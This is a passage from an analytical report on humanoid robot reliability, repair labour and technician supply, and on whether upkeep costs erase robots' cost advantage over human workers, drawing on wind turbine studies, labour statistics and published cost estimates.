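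Humanoids need not take as long as arms did to become reliable, because in the Duane model reliability depends on cumulative operating hours rather than years. If the world's arms had worked 10,000 times as many hours by 2015 as by 1975 (an invented figure), their improvement would imply an exponent of 0.27 to 0.47, well within the handbook's range. A humanoid industry that built millions of robots within a few years would accumulate hours much faster. The history of arms is therefore compatible with rapid improvement, but it can't confirm the model without a record of the hours they worked.

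### Wind turbines improved in some ways and got worse in others

Wind turbines give less reason for optimism. They are machines with motors, gears and electronics that work outdoors for years, and their makers have had decades to improve them. In *Reliability and O&M key performance indicators of onshore and offshore wind turbines*, Walgern, Stratmann and colleagues (2026) used maintenance reports covering more than 4,200 turbine-years and found that onshore turbines averaged 3.3 failures a year each, counting only failures that required a new component. An older German study of smaller turbines found 2.4. The two studies may define failure differently, but they show no sign of a 20-fold improvement.

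Size explains much of this. *Field-Data-Based Wind Turbine Reliability Modelling* (Walgern, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same data to separate the effect of a turbine's size from that of when it entered service. For turbines of the same size in similar locations, failures fell by about 1.4% for each later year of entry. Doubling a turbine's power raised its failures by about 50%, enough to cancel 29 years of that progress. If a robot's MTBF started at 500 hours and improved by 1.4% a year, it would reach only about 575 hours after a decade.

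Failures in the gears and other parts of the drive train fell by about 5% for each later year, as did power converter failures. But rotor failures, excluding the mechanism that angles the blades, rose by almost 10% a year. The researchers suspect that makers' move to slimmer, more flexible blades is partly responsible. Humanoid makers could face the same problem if they use each improvement in robot joints to build a stronger robot or a more delicate hand.

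Removing parts worked much better than refining them. Turbines whose rotors drive the generator directly, without a gearbox, had 68% fewer drive-train failures than geared ones. Ordinary progress of 5% a year would take about 22 years to achieve the same reduction. The comparison slightly favors the simpler design because it has fewer drive-train parts that can fail, but owners still benefit from having fewer failures. A robot maker might improve reliability more by using a hand with fewer joints than by refining a complicated one for years.

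Reliability also differs a great deal between makers. The least reliable of four offshore turbine makers had 1.6 to 2.4 times as many failures per megawatt as its rivals. A young robot industry probably has a similar spread, so average reliability could rise fairly quickly if the worst makers copied the best or went out of business.

### What AI could speed up

Robot reliability could improve faster than in the past if AI does more of the engineering. Better design tools could catch faults before anyone builds the robot. In the worked example, doubling the initial MTBF saves most of the running time needed later. The Department of Defense also stresses starting with a reliable design, because too many of its programmes began with unreliable ones and then missed their targets.

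Simulation could add experience without wearing out any hardware. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a version of the Crow-AMSAA model to estimate how much testing self-driving cars need, and it counts simulated miles as well as real ones. This makes sense for driving errors, as it would for a humanoid that keeps tripping. It works less well for a cable that rubs against a bracket, because a simulator will show the damage only if somebody has modelled the rubbing, and many early faults are ones nobody thought to model.

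Connecting robots in fleets should also improve reliability. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Corpuz and Bogle, 2026) describes how Agility Robotics manages warehouse humanoids through cloud software, using methods that internet companies developed to keep their services running. Once engineers find a software fault, they can correct it on every robot almost at once, whereas they have to fit a new gearbox to each robot by hand. Interventions will therefore probably decline faster than hardware failures.

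Wind farms already use machine learning to spot failing parts in sensor data. This can reduce downtime, but the parts still fail, so MTBF rises only if engineers also learn why. That can be difficult even with plenty of data. Walgern and colleagues recount that researchers for years mainly blamed repeated heating and cooling for wearing out turbines' power converters, until field data and examination of damaged parts showed that the climate mattered more, through corrosion and damaged insulation. An AI system might have found this sooner if it had access to thousands of broken converters, but it would have repeated the mistake if it had relied on the published research.

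Faster thinking shortens only part of the cycle of fixing a fault. As an invented example, suppose a fix takes 20 weeks: four to diagnose the fault, four to redesign the part, four to make it and eight to test it. If AI cut diagnosis and redesign to one week combined, the cycle would take 13 weeks, and a maker could complete four rounds a year instead of two or three. To go much faster, the maker would have to speed up manufacturing and testing as well.

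Testing is the hardest step to speed up. A part that must last as long as Todd's humanoid would need a three-year test. Engineers can shorten this by running parts harder. By the usual rule of thumb, motor insulation that runs 30°C hotter ages eight times as fast, so its test would take about four and a half months. But tests under extreme conditions can cause failures that normal work never would, and can miss slow problems such as a seal that hardens with age. AI might predict wear from shorter tests, though someone would still have to check the first predictions against parts that had been in use for years.

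AI seems likely to speed up early reliability gains the most, since those come from fixing obvious faults that appear within weeks. It can do less to shorten the time needed to prove that a joint lasts three years.

### Durable robots or cheap ones

Makers may also choose not to make robots last longer. As prices fall, owners may prefer a cheap robot that wears out quickly. Leaving repairs aside, a $30,000 robot that lasts three years costs $10,000 a year, while a $10,000 robot that lasts 18 months costs about $6,700 a year. A maker could improve its engineering every year and use the gains to lower the price, so that its robots still wear out just as fast.

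This would make MTBF a misleading measure of progress, much as it is for wind turbines, whose owners accepted more failures in exchange for more power. But someone would still have to deal with the extra breakdowns. Whatever the robots cost, a site with 100 of them, each working 4,000 hours a year, would have 800 failures a year at an MTBF of 500 hours and 40 at an MTBF of 10,000 hours.

Makers have more reason to build durable robots when they rent them out, because they then usually bear the cost of breakdowns. Agility, for example, supplies its humanoids as a service. Makers that rent out their robots also get the failure data and the broken parts, which they may never see if they sell the robots.

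## Who repairs the robots

Factories can increase the number of robots much faster than a country can train people to fix them. If every robot needs some of a technician's time, a shortage of technicians could limit the number of working robots even when each one would pay for itself.

### How many robots one technician can support

The number depends on how much the robots work and how much labour they need:

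robots per technician = technician's hours a year ÷ (robot's working hours a year × repair hours per working hour)

Suppose a robot needs one hour of maintenance labour for every 50 hours it works. If it works 6,000 hours a year, it needs 120 hours of that labour. A technician who works 1,800 hours a year can then maintain 15 robots, and 100 million robots would need about 6.7 million technicians.

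| Repair hours per working hour | Robots per technician | Technicians for 100 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 33 million |
| 0.05 | 6 | 17 million |
| 0.02 | 15 | 6.7 million |
| 0.01 | 30 | 3.3 million |
| 0.001 | 300 | 330,000 |

Nobody has published this ratio for a large fleet of humanoids, but a comparison with cars suggests it is about 0.02. American employers had about 705,000 car mechanics in May 2025 (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The country has roughly 250 million cars and light trucks, or about 355 per mechanic. If people drive each one for an hour a day, mechanics work about 0.014 hours per hour of driving. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the count leaves out self-employed mechanics.

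Better reliability can reduce the ratio only so far, because some of the labour is routine. Suppose the 0.02 consists of a five-hour repair every 500 working hours and an hour of planned maintenance every 100. If the mean time between failures (MTBF) rose 20-fold to 10,000 hours, the repairs would almost disappear, but the planned maintenance would remain. A technician could then support about 29 robots, less than twice as many as before. To do much better, makers would also have to design robots that need less greasing, checking and recalibration.

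Fifteen robots would also keep the technician busy every hour of the year, which is too busy. Breakdowns come at random, so a fully booked technician soon has a queue. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait before a repair starts is:

wait = repair time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

When repairs take five hours and a technician is busy 75% of the time, robots wait an average of 15 working hours. If the technician is busy 95% of the time, the average wait rises to 95 hours, more than two working weeks. The formula overstates the wait in a small fleet, since a robot already in the queue can't break down again. Still, 11 robots may be a more realistic load than 15 for a technician working alone. Large crews need less spare capacity because their members are rarely all busy at once.

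### The technicians available today

The closest large occupation is industrial machinery mechanics, who maintain factory equipment such as conveyors and robotic welding arms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 439,640 of them in May 2025, with median pay of $31.02 an hour. If they all switched to looking after robots, with 15 robots each, they could support 6.6 million.

Specialists are much scarcer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' career guide *Electro-mechanical and Mechatronics Technologists and Technicians* covers people who operate, test and maintain robotic and other electromechanical equipment. There were about 15,000 of them in 2024, enough for 225,000 robots, and their median pay was $70,760 a year.

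A worldwide fleet of 100 million robots would need 6.7 million technicians, slightly more than the 6.1 million workers in the bureau's installation, maintenance and repair category in 2025. That category includes car mechanics and power-line repairers. Finding 6.7 million people across the world would be manageable, but training them quickly would be harder.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights*, a mechanic typically needs more than a year of on-the-job training. Millwrights, who install, repair and dismantle heavy machinery, usually serve an apprenticeship of three or four years. Each year, an apprentice gets at least 144 hours of technical instruction and up to 2,000 hours of paid work. Mechatronics technicians typically have a two-year college degree or a shorter certificate.

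These training times matter little if the fleet grows slowly. If it doubles every year and training takes one year, there must be as many trainees as qualified technicians. If training takes four years, there must be 15 trainees for each qualified technician, and few would get much help from an experienced colleague.

Current humanoid production is far too small to cause a shortage of technicians. At one technician per 15 robots, the roughly 16,000 humanoids built in 2025 would need only about 1,100 technicians, even if all of them did real work. If production reached 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030, as Denain and Rivière estimate, a single year's output would require 100,000 to 200,000 new technicians. If the fleet later doubled from 50 to 100 million in one year, it would need another 3.3 million.

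In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of American industrial machinery mechanics would grow by 16% between 2024 and 2034, an increase of 70,700. It expected automated machinery to create much of the demand. Those extra mechanics could support about a million robots if they worked on nothing else. The bureau projected growth of only 1%, or 200 jobs, for mechatronics technicians.

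The Bureau of Labor Statistics' newer *Employment Projections* (2026), for 2025 to 2035, assumes that technology will progress about as fast as it has in the past. The bureau says its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster, so the projections can't be used to estimate how many technicians a robot boom would attract. Wind turbine technicians are among the five occupations the bureau expects to grow fastest. It projects that their number will rise 29.5% in ten years, while a workforce that doubled every year would grow that much in four and a half months.

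### Staffing a fleet of delivery robots

Serve Robotics, an American company whose wheeled robots deliver restaurant meals along pavements, publishes more about its staff than most robot operators. According to its *Form 10-K*, an annual report to investors, it had over 2,000 robots and 380 employees at the end of 2025. About 49% of the employees worked in operations, or about one operations employee for every 11 robots.

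That ratio covers much more than repair. The robots start each day at a depot and return at night for charging and maintenance. Remote supervisors watch them by video and help at road crossings or when a robot can't find a way through. If a robot runs out of charge or gets damaged, somebody nearby goes out to repair it or bring it back. Serve Robotics does not divide its operations staff among these jobs.

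If all the robots worked 12 hours a day throughout the year, the company would use about 0.04 hours of operations labour per hour of robot work, twice the 0.02 assumed above. The robots probably worked less, since the fleet had grown from about 100 in two years and the company still wants to use it more heavily, so the real ratio is probably higher. But a fleet this new may have more staff than it will eventually need.

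An older figure is a better measure of how often robots need somebody to come to them. Serve's 2024 prospectus reports that, as of January 2024, fewer than one in 500 deliveries (0.2%) needed physical help. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether delivery robots can make money, takes its "physical assistance rate" from the prospectus but lists it as 0.002% of deliveries, or one in 50,000. The mistake is only in how the rate is listed, because the repair costs in *CostNav* match the correct rate.

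They also list an 80% rate of remote assistance, which seems to be a misreading. In the prospectus, 80% is the share of their surroundings that the robots could navigate on their own, rather than the share of deliveries that needed a remote operator.

Serve thought a robot could make at most 20 to 30 deliveries in a 12-hour day. At 25 a day, one call-out per 500 deliveries means one every 240 working hours. Call-outs include interventions, such as for a flat battery, as well as repairs, such as for a broken wheel, so this figure is not a mean time between failures (MTBF). It also comes from a fleet of about 100 robots in Los Angeles. Serve's report for 2025 still describes these call-outs but gives no rate alongside them.

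Routine care at the depot could easily take more labour than the call-outs. Serve said in its 2024 prospectus that staff cleaned the robots, did regular maintenance and ran diagnostic tests before sending them out each morning. They also occasionally replaced worn tyres, motors and batteries. If the daily routine takes ten minutes per robot and a call-out takes an hour (both invented figures), the routine takes 0.014 hours of labour for each hour a robot works, and the call-outs take 0.004. The total is close to 0.02 hours, and replacing worn parts would add to it.

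Supervision takes far more time than either. In early 2024, one Serve supervisor could monitor up to four moving robots, so each hour of robot work took at least 0.25 hours of a supervisor's time. At that rate, 100 million robots working 6,000 hours each would need 83 million supervisors, more than 12 times the number of technicians. Tommoro's humanoid would need a similar amount of help, by the earlier estimate of 13 minutes an hour. So a shortage of people to help stuck robots could limit the fleet long before a shortage of technicians does.

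But software updates should reduce interventions faster than they reduce repairs, and a remote supervisor can work from another country. Software also affects how often somebody has to go out to a robot. Kim and colleagues tested seven navigation systems in simulation, and the robot collided badly enough to need physical help in 9% to 36% of runs, depending on the system. The system that completed the most deliveries needed help in 20% of simulated runs and in two of eight real ones. That is about 100 times Serve's rate, though the simulated pavements were deliberately difficult. Many of those robots would only need somebody to stand them upright, but some would come back with broken parts.

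### How much repair robots could do themselves

If robots did 95% of the repair work, one person could support 300 robots instead of 15, and a fleet of 100 million would need only about 330,000 technicians. Even if each repair took a robot four times as long as it would take a person, repairs would take up only about 8% of the fleet's hours.

Diagnosis is the easiest part of repair to automate. A mechanic who notices a vibration has to decide whether it comes from a worn belt, a weak bearing or something else, then take the machine apart, replace the part and test the result. AI can already help with diagnosis if the robot records enough data about its motors and temperatures. If diagnosis takes 30% of repair time (an invented figure), automating it completely would raise the number of robots per technician from 15 to 21, which is a useful gain, but people would still have to do the other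 70% of the work.

AI diagnosis might help more by shortening technicians' training. With an AI system to identify the fault and explain each step, a person with steady hands and little experience could do many repairs. If that cut training from a year to a month, a fleet that doubled every year would need about six trainees per 100 technicians instead of 100.

Swappable parts change who repairs robots and where. Suppose every repair takes four hours today. With a modular design, someone on site could swap a broken forearm in 15 minutes and send it to a central workshop, where a technician would spend two hours mending it. One on-site worker could then handle 240 robots, though counting the workshop staff as well, each worker would support about 27. The owner would also need a stock of spare forearms, which is a significant cost while precision gearboxes are scarce.

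A central workshop also makes repair easier for robots to do. They are better at repeating one task in a fixed place than at finding a fault in a cramped corner of a warehouse. A workshop that opens thousands of identical robot forearms a week could build special fixtures for the job, as factories do. Robots should be able to swap batteries or whole limbs fairly soon if manufacturers design the connections for it.

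Taking a damaged forearm apart is much harder. Its screws may have seized, its cables may have frayed in unexpected places, and a bent casing may no longer fit the fixture. In early 2026, robots could not yet assemble even flat-pack furniture, which is new and comes with instructions, so general repair will probably be one of the later physical jobs they learn. Owners may instead scrap badly damaged modules and leave robots only the simple repairs.

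It also matters whether the 95% refers to the number of repairs or the hours they take, because the repairs left for people will usually be the difficult ones. If 5% of repairs each take a person five times as long as an ordinary one, they make up about 21% of the labour, so one person could support about 72 robots rather than 300.

If robots of the same design repair each other, a batch of bad wrist cables or a faulty software update could stop the repair robots along with the rest of the fleet. An operator that had let most of its technicians go would then need all of them at the same time. This is a good reason to use a different design for the repair robots, or at least to keep some technicians.

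### What people still do in unattended factories

Lights-out manufacturing, in which factories run with nobody on the floor, is the closest thing to a test of whether machines can be kept running without people. Engineers have pursued it since the 1980s. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, a review for a robotics news site, finds that it works best when a factory makes large numbers of very similar things. A cell that machines one part for weeks can run unattended overnight if it has robots to load it and instruments to check the parts and tool wear.

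Automated plants still need people when something varies. Singh notes that a change in the product mix, or a single fixture drifting out of position, can disrupt an unattended plant. Workshops with short production runs rarely earn back the cost of the extra sensors and inspection equipment.

Maintenance staff also remain, though they may work at different times. A machine that runs alone all night can wait until morning for new tools, cleaning and repairs. Nobody works the night shift any more, but the machine may need as much labour for each hour it runs as it did before. A factory can therefore run unattended for 16 hours a day while people still do all the repairs.

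An unattended line's chance of running through the night depends on how many machines can stop it. A single robot with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 500 hours has a 97% chance of working for 16 hours without a failure. A line that stops if any one of 20 such robots fails has only a 53% chance. With arms as reliable as Toyota's, which have an MTBF of 30,000 hours, the line's chance is 99%, not counting failures in the grippers, clamps and conveyors around them. Mature fixed arms are reliable enough to run unattended overnight, but a line of humanoids would need an MTBF per robot well above 500 hours or spares that could take over.

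A plant could also try to predict failures and make the repairs before nightfall. Some companies do this with a "digital twin", a computer model of a machine fed live data from its sensors. Singh reports that, in interviews, maintenance practitioners described mostly pilot projects and narrow uses, such as flagging unusual readings. Many of these models can only display a warning, so people still have to read it, decide what to do and change the part.

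This evidence fairly weakly supports the idea that robots will soon repair robots. Engineers have had 40 years to remove people from factories, and they have succeeded mostly in automating the running of machines rather than their repair. But the machines in those factories could not see or reason well enough to repair anything, so their history may be a poor guide to what better AI could do.

### One task in 20

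Binder argues that an automated economy could still grow enormously even if only people could do a few of its tasks. If machines can do 19 of every 20 tasks, the people who used to do those 19 can all move to the twentieth. With 20 times as many people on that task, the economy can produce 20 times as much before it runs short of workers. By then, he expects, somebody will probably have automated the last task too.

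If repair is the task that remains, its size depends on how fragile and how slow the robots are. Dividing a robot's speed relative to a human by its repair hours per working hour gives the largest possible rise in output if the whole workforce did nothing but repair robots:

| Repair hours per working hour | Limit at human speed | Limit if robots are 4 times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10-fold | 2.5-fold |
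| 0.05 | 20-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.02 | 50-fold | 12.5-fold |
| 0.001 | 1,000-fold | 250-fold |

Binder's figure of one task in 20 corresponds to a robot that works at human speed and needs 0.05 hours of repair per working hour. At 0.02 hours, repair would allow even more growth than he assumes. His argument fails only if robots are both slow and fragile, which would also make them a poor purchase.

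If a robot needs 0.25 hours of supervision as well as 0.02 hours of repair per hour of operation, the limit at human speed falls from 50-fold to less than fourfold. If that robot is also four times slower than a person, people spend more time helping it than doing the job themselves would take. The argument therefore depends on AI good enough to make interventions rare. Binder assumes this, since he is writing about machines that can do all the cognitive work people do.

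It is harder to say whether the freed workers could do the repairs. Binder's argument treats workers as interchangeable, so a redundant cashier or warehouse picker counts as a technician straight away. In practice, only a small share of them would have to retrain. Fifteen robots that each work 6,000 hours a year at human speed replace about 50 full-time workers, so one in 50 would have to become a technician to maintain them. At a quarter of human speed, one in 12 or 13 would. The pay would help to attract them, since the median industrial machinery mechanic earns 37% more per hour than the median American production worker.

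The timing is less favourable, because robots must be working before they free people from their jobs, and by then technicians must already know how to repair them. Somebody has to start training technicians a year or more before the robots arrive, without knowing how many will come or whether the next model will need the same skills. Robot makers could do the training themselves, and those that rent out their robots have a strong reason to.

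Technicians also lose time travelling when robots are spread across many sites. A warehouse with 300 robots can employ its own crew, but a restaurant with two robots needs only about 240 hours of repair a year. That is far too little for a full-time job, so the restaurant has to share a technician with other businesses. If a two-hour repair involves two hours of driving, the technician can support only half as many robots as one who works on site. Travel is also expensive when technicians have to fly, as they do to Monterrey.

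A shortage of technicians would probably limit where robots work before it limited how many there are. Makers would sell first to large sites near their service centres, where a small crew can maintain many identical machines. Small firms, remote farms and private homes would wait longer, or would have to buy robots simple enough to repair by swapping a part. If humanoid production grew rapidly before makers had trained enough technicians, the delay would last roughly as long as training takes, perhaps one to four years with today's methods and less if AI can guide beginners through the work.

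## Whether upkeep removes the cost advantage of robots

Upkeep can cancel the saving from an expensive, slow robot, but rarely the saving from a cheap one. Suppose a robot works 20 hours a day for three years, or 21,900 hours, and its upkeep costs 220% of its price in total. The 220% comes from the million-mile car, where it was the implied cost per year. Here it covers all three years, so upkeep costs about 73% of the robot's price each year, a little more than twice Todd's allowance.

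On these terms, a $10,000 robot costs $32,000 over its life, or about $1.46 an hour for the body and its upkeep. A $100,000 robot costs about $14.60 an hour. If both robots work at half human speed, the $100,000 robot costs about $29 to do what a person does in an hour, which saves almost nothing compared with a $30-an-hour worker. Without upkeep, it would cost about $9. Upkeep raises the cost of the same work by the $10,000 robot from 91 cents to $2.92, but the employer still saves about 90%.

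### Break-even points

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026), American private employers paid an average of $46.89 per hour worked in June 2026, including benefits, but that average includes office workers. Full-time leisure and hospitality workers cost $27.95 an hour, and part-time workers across the private sector cost $25.20. Binder's $30 is therefore a fair benchmark for the physical jobs that robots might take first in the United States.

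The table's first row assumes a robot that works at half human speed and lasts three years. Its owner schedules it for 7,300 hours a year, it is available for 95% of that time, and its yearly upkeep costs a third of its purchase price. Each later row changes one of these assumptions, except the last, which changes four. The costs are per human-equivalent hour and include only the purchase price and upkeep.

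| Case | $10,000 robot | $30,000 robot | $100,000 robot | Price that breaks even at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1.92 | $5.77 | $19.23 | $156,000 |
| Free upkeep | $0.96 | $2.88 | $9.61 | $312,000 |
| Upkeep of 73% a year | $3.08 | $9.23 | $30.76 | $98,000 |
| Availability of 75% | $2.44 | $7.31 | $24.35 | $123,000 |
| Life of one year | $3.85 | $11.54 | $38.45 | $78,000 |
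| A quarter of human speed | $3.85 | $11.54 | $38.45 | $78,000 |
| All four problems together | $12.66 | $37.99 | $126.64 | $24,000 |

The $10,000 robot costs less than the worker in every row, and the $30,000 robot costs more only when all the problems occur at once. At $100,000, any one of three problems removes the saving. For comparison, Fortune (2026) reports Bank of America's estimates that the parts for a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and that Western pilot robots cost $90,000 to $100,000 to produce.

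In the starting case, a $10,000 robot costs more than the worker only if its yearly upkeep exceeds ten times its price. The limit is about three times the price for a $30,000 robot and 71% of the price for a $100,000 one. On a single shift of 2,000 hours a year, the limit falls to about 2.5 times the price for the $10,000 robot and about 62% for the $30,000 one. The $100,000 robot then loses money even if its upkeep is free, unless it lasts longer than three years.

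These percentages become unreliable as robots get cheaper, because technicians' wages don't fall with the price of robots. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026) gives an estimate of up to $9,500 a year to maintain a humanoid such as Hyundai's Atlas. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants* puts the production cost of Atlas at $140,000 at first and $30,000 once output passes 50,000 units. Annual maintenance of $9,500 would be 7% of the initial production cost and 32% of the later one.

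The cost of technicians' time gives a rough minimum for upkeep costs. An American industrial machinery mechanic earns about $31 an hour, or about $44 with typical benefits. If a robot needs 0.02 repair hours per working hour, as the comparison with cars suggested, that labour costs about $6,100 a year in the starting case. This is 6% of the price of a $100,000 robot and 61% of the price of a $10,000 one. If the robot works at half human speed, repair labour adds about $1.77 to the cost of each human-equivalent hour, which matters mainly where wages are low.

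Supervision could cost more than upkeep. Early deployments often need one person for every one to three robots, according to *Race to Infinite Labor* (Sparenblek, Dorsheimer and colleagues, 2026), a report for investors from the bank William Blair. With three robots per person and a $30 wage, supervision costs $10 per robot hour, or $20 per human-equivalent hour if the robots work at half human speed. In *Humanoids won’t scale on factory floors until costs drop*, Edwards (2026) argues that one person could supervise 50 or more robots by stepping in only when something unusual happens. Edwards co-founded Plus One Robotics, which sells parcel-handling robots that are supervised this way. At 50 robots per person, supervision would cost $1.20 per human-equivalent hour under the same assumptions.

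### Holson's budget

The robot engineer Benjie Holson published a budget for a humanoid in the newsletter *General Robots*, apparently in 2024. The robot costs $60,000 and lasts three years, so its capital cost is $20,000 a year. Every six months it needs a service, which costs about $1,000 for shipping and labour and another $1,000 in lost work during the week the robot is away. Support comes to $4,000 a year. Remote and on-site supervision adds $2,000, for a total of $26,000 a year.

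Holson compares the robot's yearly cost with that of a $30-an-hour worker on eight-hour shifts, six days a week, which is about $75,000. He deducts 15% because a robot, unlike a person, often can't switch to other tasks when the main one runs out. He then divides by three because he expects the robot to take three times as long. By this estimate, the robot does about $21,000 worth of work a year, $5,000 less than it costs.

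By the cost formula, Holson's robot delivers about 700 human-equivalent hours a year at $37 each. With free support, each hour would cost $31, still more than the worker costs. The robot's slowness matters more than its repairs, since it would break even if it worked at 41% of human speed instead of 33%. But the $37 figure is based on two services a year, or one per 1,250 working hours. If the robot needed one every 450 hours, the low end of the earlier estimate for a humanoid with joints as good as a factory arm's, the cost would rise to about $47.

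Holson called $60,000 a very low guess. A colleague who led mechanical engineering at his company thought $120,000 to $150,000 was realistic even at a volume of 10,000 robots, and Holson considered $30,000 nearly impossible. But according to eWeek's *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?*, Unitree now lists its larger H2 humanoid at $29,900. At that price, Holson's budget falls to about $16,000 a year, or $23 per human-equivalent hour, and the robot becomes cheaper than the worker. The list price doesn't show that the H2 can do a warehouse job for three years.

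How much running the robot around the clock would lower its hourly cost depends on whether it wears out or becomes obsolete first. Holson's robot works about 7,500 hours over three years. If its joints wear out after that many hours, working 7,300 hours a year would use it up in about 12 months, and the cost per hour would hardly change. If it is retired after three years because it is obsolete, the cost falls from $37 to about $18 an hour, even with service and supervision rising in line with the hours. Holson expected a robot that worked longer days to need more service and last fewer years, so the actual cost is probably between those two figures.

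### A sorting station that runs all day

In *How to Value a Technology That Does Not Exist Yet*, Segreto draws almost the opposite conclusion from a newer demonstration. In May 2026, Figure's humanoids sorted packages for 200 hours with no reported failures. During a ten-hour contest, the robots took 2.83 seconds per package and a human intern took 2.79.

Segreto prices a sorting station with two robots that take turns working and recharging. The robots cost $50,000 each, or $20,000 a year for the pair over five years. Operating them costs another $20,000 a year, mostly for wear in the joints, and the station is available 96% of the time. Staffing the same station with people around the clock would cost $219,000 a year. The robots therefore cost about $5 per human-equivalent hour, compared with about $29 for each hour people actually spend sorting.

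The robot's operating cost could rise almost tenfold before human workers became cheaper. Upkeep would have to cost $220,000 a year, or 220% of the robot's price, to remove the saving.

Durability is the weak point. Segreto's robots must each work about 22,000 hours, which he acknowledges no humanoid has demonstrated. By the rule used for the BMW trial, 200 hours without a failure shows only that the mean time between failures (MTBF) is probably above 67 hours. The station also needs a steady supply of packages day and night. Even if both conditions are met, a humanoid may not be the best machine to buy. Segreto thinks a belt sorter would probably be better value for this job, and Edwards puts specialised parcel robots at 1,300 to nearly 3,000 picks an hour, compared with about 1,000 in the best humanoid demonstrations.

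Package sorting is also easy to do quickly. *Models Matter* (2026), a study of robots learning jobs that involve contact, such as assembly, estimates that one arm working 24 hours does about 75% of what a person does in eight, which is a quarter of human speed. The system costs about $60,000, and the study's energy figures imply a life of about 20,000 hours, so the robot costs $12 for the work a person does in an hour. Annual upkeep at a third of the purchase price would raise that to about $21.

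### What investors and advocates assume

Several widely quoted estimates are far lower than Holson's, and most leave out the assumptions a buyer would need to check them.

Seba, Dorr and Libby, in *Near-zero cost labor*, expected humanoids to cost between $2 and $10 an hour from 2025. They write for RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts rapid disruption by new technologies. They divide a lifetime cost of $40,000 to $200,000 by about 20,000 hours (three years at 7,000 hours a year). The lifetime cost is meant to include operating costs, but they describe those as very low from the start and give no figure for maintenance. They also don't adjust for robots working more slowly than people. If their range covers little more than the purchase price, Todd's allowance for upkeep would roughly double it to between $4 and $20 an hour. If the robots also worked at half human speed, the cost of the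 same work would double again.

RethinkX's later *How much will robots cost in the future* is more cautious. It acknowledges that early robots are less reliable and don't last as long, and it puts current rental rates at roughly $10 to $30 an hour. Rental rates should be higher than costs because they include the supplier's profit, but the gap between these rates and RethinkX's first estimate suggests that the estimate was too low.

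The consultancy Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* projects an operating cost of about $2 an hour for an advanced humanoid priced at $20,000 to $30,000. It doesn't state the robot's life, its yearly hours or its upkeep. A $25,000 robot that works 20 hours a day for three years, or 21,900 hours, costs $1.14 an hour before upkeep. Upkeep could then be about 25% of the price each year without pushing the total above $2. The projection is achievable for a robot that works these hours at human speed. If the robot worked 2,000 hours a year for five years, the purchase price alone would be $2.50 an hour.

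Roland Berger also reports that advanced robotic hands currently last less than a year in volume use. It expects the hands to cost about $1,400 per robot by 2035, so replacing them yearly would add about 20 cents an hour to round-the-clock work, excluding labour. That would be affordable, but today's hands cost more.

William Blair's web summary of its investor report suggests that robots' operating costs could fall below $10 an hour by the early 2030s, but it doesn't give their working life, hours of use or maintenance. The full report gives the same figure for the same period as the cost of collecting an hour of robot training data, so the summary may have mislabeled it as an operating cost. The bank also discloses that it seeks business from companies it covers.

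In the full report, Sparenblek and colleagues set durability targets of five to eight years of service, yearly maintenance costs of no more than 5% to 10% of the robot's price, and a mean time between failures of at least 20,000 to 60,000 hours. A $30,000 robot that only just met these targets would cost about $1.23 an hour to buy and maintain if it ran 7,300 hours a year. Even if it worked at half speed, that would leave plenty of money for supervision before the cost reached $10 an hour.

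Current robots fall far short of those targets. For robots that rely on early Chinese actuators, the motor-and-gear units in the joints, Sparenblek and colleagues put the mean time between failures at around 10,000 hours in light or laboratory use. In real work, they put the chance of at least one actuator failure within a few hundred hours at about 50%. These figures are consistent if the 10,000 hours refers to a single actuator. A robot with 28 of them would have an even chance of a failure within about 250 hours.

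| Estimate | Price | Life | Hours a year | Yearly upkeep | Speed | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holson | $60,000 | 3 years | 2,500 | $4,000, half of it lost work | One-third of human | $37 |
| Segreto | $100,000 for two | 5 years | 8,400 | $20,000, including software | Near human | $5 |
| Seba and colleagues | $40,000–$200,000 | 3 years | 7,000 | "Very low" | No deduction | $2–$10 |
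| Roland Berger | $20,000–$30,000 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | $2 |
| William Blair | $20,000–$30,000 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Under $10 |

Most of the gap between Holson and Segreto comes from speed and working hours. Their robots cost similar amounts, and Segreto's upkeep is higher. None of the upkeep figures is based on published maintenance records from humanoids. A trade article that Kim and colleagues reproduce puts yearly maintenance for ordinary service robots at 10% to 20% of the price, with extra costs for humanoids that need a specialist technician. Todd's allowance of one third still looks sensible for a new kind of machine.

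### When one robot stops the whole line

All of these estimates count an hour of downtime as an hour of lost work from one robot. On a production line the loss can be much larger, because one stopped robot can leave every other station idle.

Fang, Tao and Li (2026), in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, use a simple formula for this. If each of *n* stations completes its step with probability ρ, and the stations fail independently, the chance that the whole line completes a cycle is:

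line yield = ρ^n

If a line has 50 stations and each works 99% of the time, the line completes a full cycle only 60.5% of the time. That rises to about 95% if each station works 99.9% of the time, and to 99.5% if each works 99.99% of the time.

Fang and colleagues conclude that a line at 99% needs people watching it almost continuously, while one at 99.99% could be managed remotely. The second conclusion may be optimistic. If a cycle takes one minute, the line at 99.99% still fails every 200 minutes or so, about seven times a day. At 99.9% it fails every 20 minutes. Most failures would be dropped or misplaced parts that need intervention, and a remote operator can't always pick a part up off the floor.

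Hardware failures are rarer but last longer. A line of 50 robots, each with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 500 hours, breaks down on average once every 10 hours of running. If each breakdown stops the line for 24 hours, the line runs only 29% of the time, even though each robot on its own would be available 95% of the time. To keep the line running 95% of the time with the same repair time, each robot would need an MTBF of about 23,000 hours, which only the better factory arms reach.

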